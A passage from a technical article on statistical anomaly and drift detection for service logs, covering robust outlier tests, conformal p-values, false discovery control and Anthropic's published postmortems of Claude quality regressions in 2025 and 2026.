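| 3.7% (lowest normal day) | −0.65 | −1.35 |

A three-sigma rule flags nothing when it uses the mean and standard deviation, but it flags all three spikes and no normal day when it uses the median and MAD. The second version is the **Hampel rule**, which flags any value more than three scaled MADs from the median of its window. Engineers often centre the window on the value they are checking, but a live monitor has only past values.

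The ordinary ESD test would also have found the three spikes if its outlier limit was at least three. After it removes 9.4 and 9.0, the remaining spike, 8.8, has a score of 3.29, above the critical value of 2.46. Using the median and MAD matters more when there are many anomalies or when the anomalies are only moderately far out. In one Twitter series with a long disturbed stretch, the test flagged 1.11% of the points with the mean and standard deviation and 29.68% with the median and MAD. Hochenbaum and colleagues consider the second figure correct.

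The Hampel rule's robustness also prolongs its alarms after a lasting jump to a much higher level. With a 30-day window, it alarms for fifteen days, until half the window is at the new level, while the three-sigma chart alarms for three. The twelve extra days of alarms give the operator more warning of a real fault, but they are false alarms if a harmless update caused the jump.

### The price of the median

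On normally distributed data without outliers, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise, and the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many as the standard deviation. The refusal rates above show how inaccurate the MAD can be in a short window. The twelve normal days have a standard deviation of 0.207, but the MAD's estimate is 0.297, which is 43% too high. In another window the estimate might be far too low, and ordinary days would then set off the alarm.

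For this reason, the critical values of the ESD test no longer give the intended false-alarm rate. Rosner derived them for the mean and standard deviation, and Hochenbaum and colleagues kept them when they changed the statistic. An operator can find new critical values by simulating many windows without anomalies, each of the right length, and checking how large the highest score usually is. The simulated data should have the same correlation between neighbouring readings as the real log.

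The MAD is also zero whenever more than half of the values are identical. If a tool fails on fewer than half of all days, the median number of daily failures and the MAD are both zero, so a single failure gets an infinite score. The operator then needs a minimum value for the scale or a test designed for counts.

### What Twitter's evaluation measured

Hochenbaum and colleagues used more than 20 datasets from Twitter's own systems. The system metrics were hourly readings over two to four weeks, and the business metrics, such as tweets per minute, covered four weeks minute by minute. They compared the robust method with an otherwise identical one that keeps the mean and standard deviation. Precision is the share of flagged points that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of real anomalies that the method flags. These are the averages at a 5% significance level:

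| Definition of a real anomaly | Metrics | Mean-based: precision, recall | Robust: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above a capacity limit | 6 system | 0.96, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Above a capacity limit | 10 business | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.43, 0.69 |
| Large residual | 6 system | 1.00, 0.34 | 0.90, 0.84 |
| Large residual | 10 business | 1.00, 0.29 | 1.00, 0.46 |
| Artificial anomaly | 8 test series | 1.00, 0.96 | 1.00, 0.97 |

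On system metrics, the robust version found far more anomalies but with lower precision. Individual results varied a lot. On one metric, precision fell from 1.00 to 0.26, so about three of every four flagged points counted as false positives.

The labels are somewhat suspect. For the first four rows, the owners of each service chose a threshold, and any point above it counted as an anomaly. The capacity limit applied to the raw reading, so flagging an unusual value at four in the morning counted as a false alarm if the value was below the limit. The behaviour threshold applied to the residual, the same number the test uses. Under that definition, either precision or recall is 1.00 for every metric, as we would expect when two cutoffs divide the same ranked list. Those results mostly show whether the test's cutoff was higher or lower than the owner's.

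Hochenbaum and colleagues inserted artificial anomalies at known positions in smoothed versions of real series. Smoothing removes the noise that causes false alarms, so the perfect precision is not surprising. Both methods found every anomaly of three standard deviations or more. At 0.75 standard deviations, recall was 0.72 for the mean-based method and 0.79 for the robust one.

In production, Twitter ran the robust test over the last 14 days of each metric and sent an email only if the previous day contained an anomaly. This avoided reporting the same bad day for two weeks. If the 5% false-alarm rate were accurate for 14 days of clean data, each metric would cause a false email about once in 280 days, and 100 metrics would cause one about every three days. Hochenbaum and colleagues did not measure the rate on clean data, so we can't tell from their results how close it was to 5%.

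The method is still in use. TDengine's *Statistical Algorithms*, the documentation for a time-series database, lists it as "shesd". Research on log text has moved towards learned models, including language models trained to predict hidden log entries. *LogCDM* (2026), which looks for drift in a graph of the system's behaviour, reaches F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.984 on HDFS and 0.870 on BGL, two public log collections.

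### Updates that change what normal logs look like

Removing a daily cycle works because tomorrow's cycle will resemble today's. A software update can change the cycle within minutes. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, lists poor adaptation to logs that change after updates as a weakness of traditional detectors.

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a parking service that used between 22% and 52% of its processor capacity before a software update. Afterwards, its use often dropped to zero and peaked near 100%. The system recommended retraining only when three drift detectors agreed, which they did about ten minutes after the update. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but one update isn't enough to measure by how much.

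*Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines* (Wani, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) reports a more systematic test of a drift detector at IBM Research. The method converts each log line into a template by removing the variable parts of the text, then counts how often each template occurs in every ten-second window. Lines that match no known template go into one of two "unknown" groups. The baseline is the set of template frequencies in the training logs.

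A Bayes factor then compares two explanations of the new counts: that the old frequencies still hold, or that they have changed to fit the recent logs. The detector raises an alarm when the odds in favour of a change exceed 20 to 1, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/20 = 5\%$. If the model of normal logs is right and the factor uses the full history, the probability of ever raising a false alarm should stay below 5%.

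For the test, Wani and colleagues took 300,000 log lines from 2020 and the same number from 2022, from five services. Each simulated run had 1,000 windows. The first 500 came from the 2020 logs, and from window 501 onwards the simulation mixed in lines from 2022. They repeated each setting 50 times. With a lasting 30% share of new lines, the detector never missed the change, but it often alarmed before there was one:

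| Service | False alarm, last 100 windows | Delay | False alarm, full history | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0% | 76 | 0% | 187 |
| MMR | 20% | 23 | 0% | 44 |
| NLU | 86% | 36 | 30% | 67 |
| STR | 84% | 55 | 22% | 130 |
| STRS | 8% | 76 | 0% | 200 |

The false-alarm columns show the share of runs with an alarm between windows 100 and 500, a period of just over an hour. The delays are in ten-second windows and exclude runs with an earlier false alarm.

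Using only the last 100 windows roughly halves the delay. With the full history, new evidence must first cancel the old evidence for the baseline. The CUSUM avoids this wait by resetting at zero. But discarding old evidence also gives random fluctuations more chances to cross the threshold, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies. Wani and colleagues leave a corrected threshold to future work.

The guarantee should cover the full history, so the 22% and 30% there need another explanation. Most likely the model of normal logs was wrong for those two services, because it treats log lines as independent draws with fixed frequencies, whereas real lines tend to come in bursts. A preliminary check had cast doubt on the model for STR but not for NLU, so passing the check was not enough to rule out this problem.

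The changes were easy to detect. At most 1% of the 2022 count vectors overlapped with the 2020 templates, so most of the new lines were of unknown types. An update that only changes how often familiar lines appear would be harder to detect.

In a second experiment, Wani and colleagues deliberately caused failures in a demonstration application, starting with slow responses in two services and spreading to three more. The Bayes factor rose sharply, as it had for the new software version, so they ask a person to decide whether to retrain.

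### Retraining on recent logs

In *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024) compared policies for retraining anomaly detectors, using 67 series of hourly Yahoo traffic and 17 series of Amazon server metrics recorded every five minutes. They used the first half of each series for training and the second half for testing. They retrained the Yahoo detectors weekly and the Amazon detectors daily, either on the full history or on a sliding window of the most recent data. They also tried retraining only when a drift detector reported a change.

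Their main detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and raises an alarm when its reproduction error is too large. Its average F1 scores were:

| Retraining policy | Yahoo | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| On schedule, full history | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| On schedule, sliding window | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| After detected drift, full history | 0.40 | 0.34 |
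| After detected drift, sliding window | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Retraining helped, especially on recent data, but the best policy had a precision of only 0.46 on the Yahoo data, so more than half of its alarms were false. Retraining only when drift was detected usually did slightly worse than retraining on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the drift detector missed some changes.

Favoring recent data doesn't help every detector. With the sliding window, the score of a method that searches the frequency spectrum for anomalies fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on Yahoo, probably because the method needs a long series. Old data also matter when old events can return. In *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026), a classifier of web attacks scored 0.596 on a mixture of old and new attack types before retraining. Retraining raised the score to 0.695 with new data alone and to 0.811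 with old and new data together.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues assumed that they knew which training points were anomalous, and removed them before training the autoencoder. They then set the alarm threshold at the largest error on the remaining data. Most operators lack such labels, and without them one faulty hour in the training data can set the threshold. If normal errors stay below 0.2 and the fault has an error of 0.5, the threshold becomes 0.5, and later faults of that size go undetected. The autoencoder may also learn to reproduce the fault, which makes the fault's error small.

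Simple control limits can come to treat faults as normal in the same way. Suppose the daily refusal rate averages 4.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the upper three-sigma limit is 4.6%. A faulty update raises the average to 4.4%, and the daily rate may stay below the limit for some days. If the operator recalculates the limits from the last fourteen days, after two weeks the baseline is 4.4% and the limit is 5.0%. A second fault that raises the rate to 4.8% would have crossed the old limit but stays below the new one. Using the median as the baseline only delays this, because after a week the faulty days make up half of the window.

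Retraining after detected drift carries an extra risk because the fault itself may trigger the retraining. An operator can reduce this risk by comparing new scores with both the recent baseline and an older one that someone has checked. In the example, a day at 4.8% is two standard deviations above the recent baseline but four above the old one.

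## Flagging single log records against a contaminated reference set

The monitors described so far mostly test one number per hour or per day. An operator may also want to flag single records, such as one agent run out of a million. A machine-learning detector can give each record an anomaly score, but the distribution of scores for normal records is usually unknown, so the operator can't use it to set limits. A **conformal p-value** doesn't require knowing this distribution, because it is computed by ranking the new score among the scores of past records, called the reference set. Those past records usually come from the same logs, and some may contain unnoticed faults. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured how much such faults matter in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*.

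### Ranking a new record among past ones

If the reference set has $n$ scores and a higher score means a more unusual record, the p-value of a new record is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}$$

With 999 reference records, a new record that scores above all of them gets $p = 0.001$, and one that scores below 49 of them gets $p = 0.05$.

The p-value is valid if the new record, when normal, is exchangeable with the reference records. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the highest $k$ with probability $k/1{,}000$. The chance that $p$ is at or below a threshold $\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the scores. This holds even for a useless detector, which would miss anomalies but not raise extra false alarms.

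With 999 reference records, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. If the operator flags records at that level, a million normal records produce about 1,000 flags on average.

That average is over many possible reference sets, and an operator has only one. Flagging at 0.001 means flagging every record that scores above the highest reference score, which may be unusually low or high. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the resulting false-alarm rate. With 999 reference records and a threshold of 0.001, the true rate has a 13.5% chance of being more than twice the intended one, or over 2,000 false flags per million, and a 9.5% chance of being less than a tenth of it. The relative spread is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so keeping the rate typically within 10% of 0.001 takes about 100,000 reference records.

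A shared reference set also makes the p-values of different records dependent. If its scores happen to be low, all new records get lower p-values together. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal records is $1/(n+2)$, here about 0.001. This is tiny for one pair, but the effect adds up over many records. For example, Fisher's combination test adds the logarithms of a batch's p-values to check whether the batch contains any outliers. When the batch is three times as large as the reference set, Fisher's test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% in large samples. For one reference set in ten, the rate is above 71%.

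An operator can correct for an unlucky reference set by raising every p-value. Bates and colleagues propose adjustments that make the p-values valid for at least 90% of reference sets. With 1,000 reference records, one of these adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

### Masking through the reference set

Suppose ten of the 999 reference records are old faults that score at least as high as a new anomaly. The new anomaly's p-value is then at least $11/1{,}000 = 0.011$, so a test at the 1% level misses it even if every normal record scores far lower. The old faults mask the anomaly through their rank rather than by inflating a standard deviation, so the p-value depends on how many of them score at least as high as the anomaly, not on how much higher they score. A new anomaly that scores above every reference record still gets a p-value of 0.001.

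The old faults also lower the false-alarm rate. If the reference set contains $n_0$ normal records and $n_1$ outliers, Bashari and colleagues prove that for a normal new record

$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\left(1 - \alpha - \bar F_1\right)$$

where $\bar F_1$ is the expected share of the reference outliers that score at or below the cutoff for flagging. With ten outliers, all above the cutoff, and $\alpha = 2\%$, the bound is $0.02 - (10/990) \times 0.98 = 0.0101$. Counting gives the same answer. A record is flagged when at most 19 reference scores reach its own, and the old faults take up ten of those places. A normal record must therefore rank among the top ten of 990 normal ones. Outliers in 1% of the reference set have halved the false-alarm rate.

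*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) calls this failing safe, with exceptions for adversarial contamination, outliers with low scores and contamination in the detector's training data. If the training data are separate from the reference set, the formula limits how much outliers in the reference set can raise the false-alarm rate. Even if all ten outliers score below the cutoff, the rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%. But "safe" refers only to false alarms. An attacker who places ten extreme records in the reference set can hide later records of the same kind from a test at the 1% level.

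### What contamination cost on nine datasets

Bashari and colleagues used three tabular datasets (space shuttle data, credit card transactions and the KDD Cup 1999 network data) and six image datasets. In the image datasets, the normal items were pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection and the outliers came from six other collections. The reference sets held 2,500 tabular records or 3,000 images, with the same share of outliers as the training data. They tested on 950 normal items and 50 outliers, and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits of each dataset.

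The table gives averages over the six image datasets at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Each cell shows the actual false-alarm rate and then the share of outliers detected.

| Reference set | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.8%, 21% | 0.5%, 16% | 0.4%, 12% |
| Highest scores removed without checking | 1.7%, 34% | 2.7%, 44% | 3.6%, 50% |
| 50 highest scores labelled, outliers removed | 1.0%, 25% | 1.0%, 24% | 0.8%, 22% |
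| All outliers removed | 1.0%, 25% | 1.0%, 25% | 0.9%, 24% |

With a clean reference set, the detection rate hardly changes as the contamination of the training data rises from 1% to 5%. So nearly all of the fall from 21% to 12% in the first row comes from ranking new images against old outliers. The detector was also fairly weak on these images, missing three-quarters of the outliers even with a clean reference set.

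When an operator has no labels, deleting the most suspicious reference records can raise the false-alarm rate. Bashari and colleagues deleted as many of the highest-scoring images as there were outliers in the set. Many of the deleted images were normal, and without them ordinary new images looked extreme. With 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate was 3.6 times the target. The higher detection rates in that row come mostly from the looser threshold, which would raise detection in any test.

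Their own method, Label-Trim, has a person label the 50 highest-scoring reference records and removes only the confirmed outliers. High-scoring normal records stay in the set, so the cutoff does not fall too far. At the 1% target with 5% contamination, 50 labels recovered about four-fifths of the relative gain in detection that a clean reference set would bring. At a 2% target they recovered a little over half, because the cutoff is further down the ranking and more of the outliers above it are unlabeled.

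The proof that Label-Trim keeps its false-alarm rate close to its target assumes at most $\alpha(n+1)$ labels, which is 30 for 3,000 images and a 1% target. Using 50 labels did not cause excess false alarms in the experiments, but the proof does not cover that many.

Using the 50 labels on a random sample, to get a small but clean reference set, worked much worse. The smallest possible p-value is about 1/51, or 0.0196, so a test at the 1% level can never flag anything. A test at the 2% level needs at least 49 clean records, because with 48 the smallest p-value is 1/49, which is above 0.02. Two outliers among the 50 labelled records are therefore enough to stop it from flagging anything.

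The random splits made these experiments easier than monitoring a live log because they spread the outliers evenly and guaranteed that normal test items were exchangeable with normal reference items. Faults in a log come in bursts, so one week's reference set might contain no faults while the next week's contains hundreds, far more than 50 labels could remove.

### Controlling the share of false flags

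Even a valid p-value can lead to mostly false flags when anomalies are rare. Suppose a million records include 500 real anomalies, all of which score above the 999 reference records. Flagging at 0.001 catches all 500 but also flags about 1,000 normal records, so two-thirds of the flags are false. The **false discovery rate** is the expected value of this share. The standard way to control it is the **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure**. For $m$ records and a target $\alpha$, the steps are:

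1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $\alpha k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which it is at or below that limit, and flag the $k$ records with the smallest p-values.

With 100 records and a 10% target, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0015, 0.0022 and 0.0028, and no larger p-value is within its limit, the procedure flags all three records, although the first two p-values exceed their own limits. The generalized ESD test has the same kind of rule.

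The limits are set this way because flagging every record with a p-value at or below $\alpha k/m$ should catch at most about $m \times \alpha k/m = \alpha k$ normal records, a share $\alpha$ of the $k$ flags. The original proof assumed independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that the procedure also works for p-values that share a reference set, because they are positively dependent, but the guarantee is again an average over reference sets. As *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out, the false discovery rate is itself an average, so the share of false flags in any one batch can be higher.

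A small reference set can stop the procedure from flagging anything. Deng and Fu (2026) note in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that the procedure must flag at least $m/((n+1)\alpha)$ records or none, because no p-value is below $1/(n+1)$. With 999 reference records and a 10% target, that minimum is 1% of all records. The procedure flags records if 1% of them have the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, or if 2% have p-values of at most 0.002, and so on. In a million records, the 500 anomalies and 1,000 normal records at 0.001 total 1,500, far fewer than the 10,000 required, so the operator would normally see no flags.

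To get around the minimum p-value, Deng and Fu study replacing each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower possible value. They find that this can produce additional flags but is not generally a substitute for a larger reference set. In the example, the p-values of the 1,500 tied records would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.001. The $k$-th smallest would be about $0.00000067k$, well above its limit of $0.0000001k$.

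About 20,000 clean reference records would be enough to flag the 500 anomalies, since the smallest possible p-value would then be 0.00005. Filling the set with unchecked logs would not help. A reference set sampled at random from the same traffic contains the same share of anomalies, and every new record, anomalous or not, is exchangeable with it. The procedure then has at most a 10% chance of flagging anything in a batch, however large the reference set is.

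### Spending an error budget on an endless stream

Benjamini-Hochberg needs the whole batch of p-values before it can flag any record. For sequential data, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents the software package nonconform, suggests online variants of the procedure. These flag or pass each record as it arrives and allocate a limited false-alarm probability across the records.

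Record $t$ gets a threshold $\alpha_t$, and the monitor flags it if its p-value is at or below that threshold. Since $\alpha_t$ is also the largest chance of a false alarm on that record, the sum of the thresholds so far is a cautious estimate of the number of false alarms. A widely used method called LORD keeps

$$\frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \cdots + \alpha_T}{\max(1, \text{number of flags so far})} \le \alpha$$

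Each test uses part of the budget, and each flag after the first adds $\alpha$ to it. If the monitor never flags anything, its thresholds can add up to at most $\alpha$, so they have to shrink towards zero. After a long period without flags, the monitor can no longer detect even an obvious anomaly, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

Conformal p-values make alpha-death worse. With 999 reference records, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a threshold below that can never lead to a flag, and a budget of 0.1 covers at most 100 thresholds of 0.001. To keep working, the monitor has to flag at least one record in every 100 on average, the same 1% as in the batch procedure.

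Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, changed the method so that it gradually forgets the past. At every step, they multiply the counts of past flags and past false flags by a factor $\delta$ slightly below 1. Old spending also fades, so the threshold never has to fall below

$$\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that they add to the count of flags to avoid dividing by zero. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the minimum is 0.0001. A monitor with conformal p-values would need at least 9,999 reference records to make use of it.

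The guarantee also changes. At each moment, it limits the expected ratio of the faded count of false flags to the sum of $\eta$ and the faded count of all flags. It holds even on a stream without anomalies, where every flag is false, because most moments have no recent flags and the ratio is then close to zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the flags an operator receives are real. At a minimum threshold of 0.0001, a million normal records produce at least about 100 false flags. If the stream also contains ten real anomalies and the monitor catches them all, more than 90% of its flags are false.

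Rebjock and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 values in which between 0.01% and 90% were anomalies. As anomalies became rarer, the older methods soon detected almost none of them. The new versions still detected a substantial share, but a growing proportion of their flags were false.

They also tested the methods on the Server Machine Dataset, in which 4.16% of the time points are anomalous. Neither the old nor the new versions of the methods kept the ordinary false discovery rate close to its target, though both came closer on the fading version of that rate. The way the p-values were calculated may partly explain this. They came from a normal curve fitted to recent values, and each time point got the smallest p-value among all its metrics, which raises the false-alarm rate.

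The standard proof for LORD assumes that the p-values of normal records are independent of all others. Rebjock and colleagues extend the fading version to p-values that each depend only on the last few, by delaying the budget added for each flag. A fixed reference set violates this condition because all the p-values in the stream depend on it. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues would avoid the problem for at least 90% of reference sets, since they are valid and independent once the reference set is fixed. But they are larger, so the operator would need even more reference records. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) reports that both false and missed detections are very sensitive to the size of the reference set.

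### When normal records drift away from the reference set

All of these guarantees require normal new records to be exchangeable with the normal records in the reference set. Baseline drift breaks this condition and can produce too many flags or too few. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff flags the top 0.1%, or 1,000 of every million normal records. If drift raises the scores by one standard deviation, the number of flags rises to about 18,000. If drift lowers them by the same amount, the number falls to about 20, and real anomalies whose scores have also dropped are harder to detect.

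Upward drift also causes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to fail. Now 1.8% of normal records have the smallest p-value, which exceeds the required 1%. At its 10% target, the procedure would flag roughly 70,000 of the million records, nearly all of them normal. It flagged nothing before the drift, so an operator could easily mistake the sudden increase for a serious fault. A conformal test martingale, which accumulates evidence from successive p-values, can test whether exchangeability still holds.

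Reweighting the reference set can correct for covariate shift, a kind of drift in which the mix of inputs changes but inputs of a given kind still produce the same distribution of scores. The operator gives each reference record a weight equal to how common its kind of input is now, divided by how common it was before. The operator then computes the p-value using sums of weights instead of counts.

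For example, suppose a reference set has 900 short prompts and 100 long ones, and half of new traffic is long prompts. Each long record gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and each short one a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, so the total weight is still 1,000. A new long prompt also has a weight of 5, so its smallest possible p-value is $5/1{,}005 \approx 0.005$, about five times as high as without weighting. The correction restores the false-alarm rate but makes rare anomalies harder to flag.

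The weighted p-value is valid for a single record, but testing many records together can produce too many false alarms. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its target false discovery rate when it uses weighted p-values, although earlier experiments by other researchers had never shown an excess. In one constructed example with 80 reference records, eight new records and a 10% target, the rate is 11.4%. The largest excess Lim found in a wider search was 51% of the target, and it required extremely unequal weights. Moderate weights and a large reference set should keep the excess small for small batches, but the proven bound grows with the number of new records and is far too loose to be useful for a million of them. Lim also gives a lowered target that guarantees control and a less strict rule of thumb that does not.

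Reweighting also requires an operator to estimate the weights, and it cannot make up for a kind of input that the reference set lacks. It does not help when the system itself changes. If a model update makes answers to the same prompts longer, and the detector scores longer answers as more unusual, the old scores no longer describe normal behaviour for any mix of prompts.

In that case the operator needs new reference records from after the update. A fresh set corrects for both kinds of drift as long as behaviour then stays stable, but it may contain new faults. Labelling its 50 highest-scoring records before use would let the operator remove some of the faulty ones. But if a fault affects 5% of a fresh set of 3,000, or 150 records, at least 100 would remain, and at the 1% level they could still mask later records with the same fault.

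## Overlapping faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

Faults in a live service start and stop on different days and reach different users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published two accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Both times, users complained for weeks before engineers found the causes.

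The postmortems give dates, models and a few percentages. Neither includes a data series, such as daily failure rates or counts of complaints, so outsiders can't work out when a control chart or a CUSUM would have raised an alarm. They can still work out how much data it would take to detect a fault of a given size in a hypothetical service.

### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access through its own API and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

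| Bug | Start | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing: short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, reaching all platforms by September 18 |
| Output corruption: TPU servers produced wildly improbable tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
| Token selection: a compiler bug could drop the most probable token | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

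The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, greatly increased that share, and it peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

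The output corruption was easier to recognise because some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The token-selection bug had been hidden by a workaround, which engineers added in December 2024 because the TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed the bug, which was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

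Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. Before a release, engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and used canary deployments, which give a new version to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

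Outright errors are much easier to detect than poor answers because a failed request leaves an error code in the log, whereas a poor answer looks like a success. When Opus 4.1 began returning errors at 13:10 UTC on September 11, the company posted a notice at 13:27, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.1* (2025).

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process, replaced the approximate token selection with an exact method, and planned better tools for investigating user reports.

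### Three product changes in 2026

| Change | Active | Models | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that kept the default |
| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Sessions with the new system prompt |

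Based on these dates, only the effort change and the caching bug overlapped, for twelve days. The instruction to write less came six days after the caching fix. But that fix came with version 2.1.101 of the client, the program that users install, so some users who had not updated may have had the caching bug and the instruction at the same time.

Anthropic lowered the effort setting on purpose, because long reasoning could make the interface appear frozen, and told users about the change in a dialog box. In its own tests, the lower setting had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. A statistical alarm would only have alerted engineers to a change they already knew about. They had misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed.

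When a user returned to a session after an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming faster. A caching bug made it delete the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued to work without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

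That 3% is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, the uncertainty, or how many other evaluations showed no drop. With enough evaluations, one will fall by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that, on an outside tracker, a change is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 4.8% on 350 tasks or 2.3% on 1,400. By the same scaling, a 3% drop would be significant only with more than 800 tasks.

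Users again reported the problems first, in early March, and neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced them. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug during testing, and one of them hid it even when engineers tested public builds. The bug also got past code reviews and automated tests, and took over a week to confirm.

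Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the public build and that it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It would also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence. The company improved its automated code review after finding that Opus 4.7 could spot the caching bug when it had the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 could not.

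One customer, benvanik (2026), had Claude analyse 6,852 Claude Code session files and published the resulting time series in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the audit to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. Claude read 6.3 files for each edit in the week of February 2, 2.8 in the week of February 16, and 1.7 in the week of March 16. The customer took the decline as a sign that the model had begun to edit code without studying it first.

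About three-quarters of that fall came before the effort change on March 4, so Anthropic's three changes can't explain that part. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed out on Hacker News (as bcherny) that Opus 4.6 had arrived on February 9 with a new default that let the model decide how long to reason. Heavier use may also explain the later part of the fall, because in early March the customer went from at most three sessions at a time to ten or more, across many more projects. The baseline also covered only two weeks, including February 9. The series is good evidence that behaviour changed in this customer's logs but poor evidence of the cause.

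### How an overall rate dilutes a fault

Suppose a hypothetical service normally fails on 5% of requests, and a bug raises that to 25% for the requests it affects. If it affects a share $f$ of all requests, the overall failure rate rises by $0.20f$. Over $n$ independent requests, the standard deviation of the failure rate is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/n}$. The rise equals three standard deviations when

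$$n = \frac{9 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{(0.20f)^2} \approx \frac{10.7}{f^2}$$

This comes to about 167,000 requests at Anthropic's initial share of 0.8%, about 420 at 16%, and 3.3 million at the 0.18% seen on Bedrock. The sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share, so a share twenty times as large needs only one four-hundredth of the data.

These sample sizes give only about a 50% chance of detecting the shift, because the expected failure rate lies exactly on the limit and the observed rate falls below it in about half of all samples. Raising that chance to 90% takes roughly twice as much data.

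If the operator tests only the affected requests, $f$ is 1 and the formula gives about 12 requests. The normal approximation is poor for so few. Twelve requests should produce 0.6 failures on average, and the three-sigma limit is 2.9, so three failures would set off the alarm. When nothing is wrong, the exact binomial probability of three or more failures is 2.0%, about fifteen times the intended false-alarm rate of 0.135%.

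An exact test at the 0.135% level raises an alarm if at least five of the twelve requests fail, which this bug would cause 16% of the time. The test needs 23 requests, with an alarm at six or more failures, to have at least an even chance of detecting the bug.

| Requests the operator tests | Share affected | Needed for about a 50% chance | Needed for about a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at the start | 0.8% | 167,000 | 343,000 |
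| All, in the worst hour | 16% | 420 | 990 |
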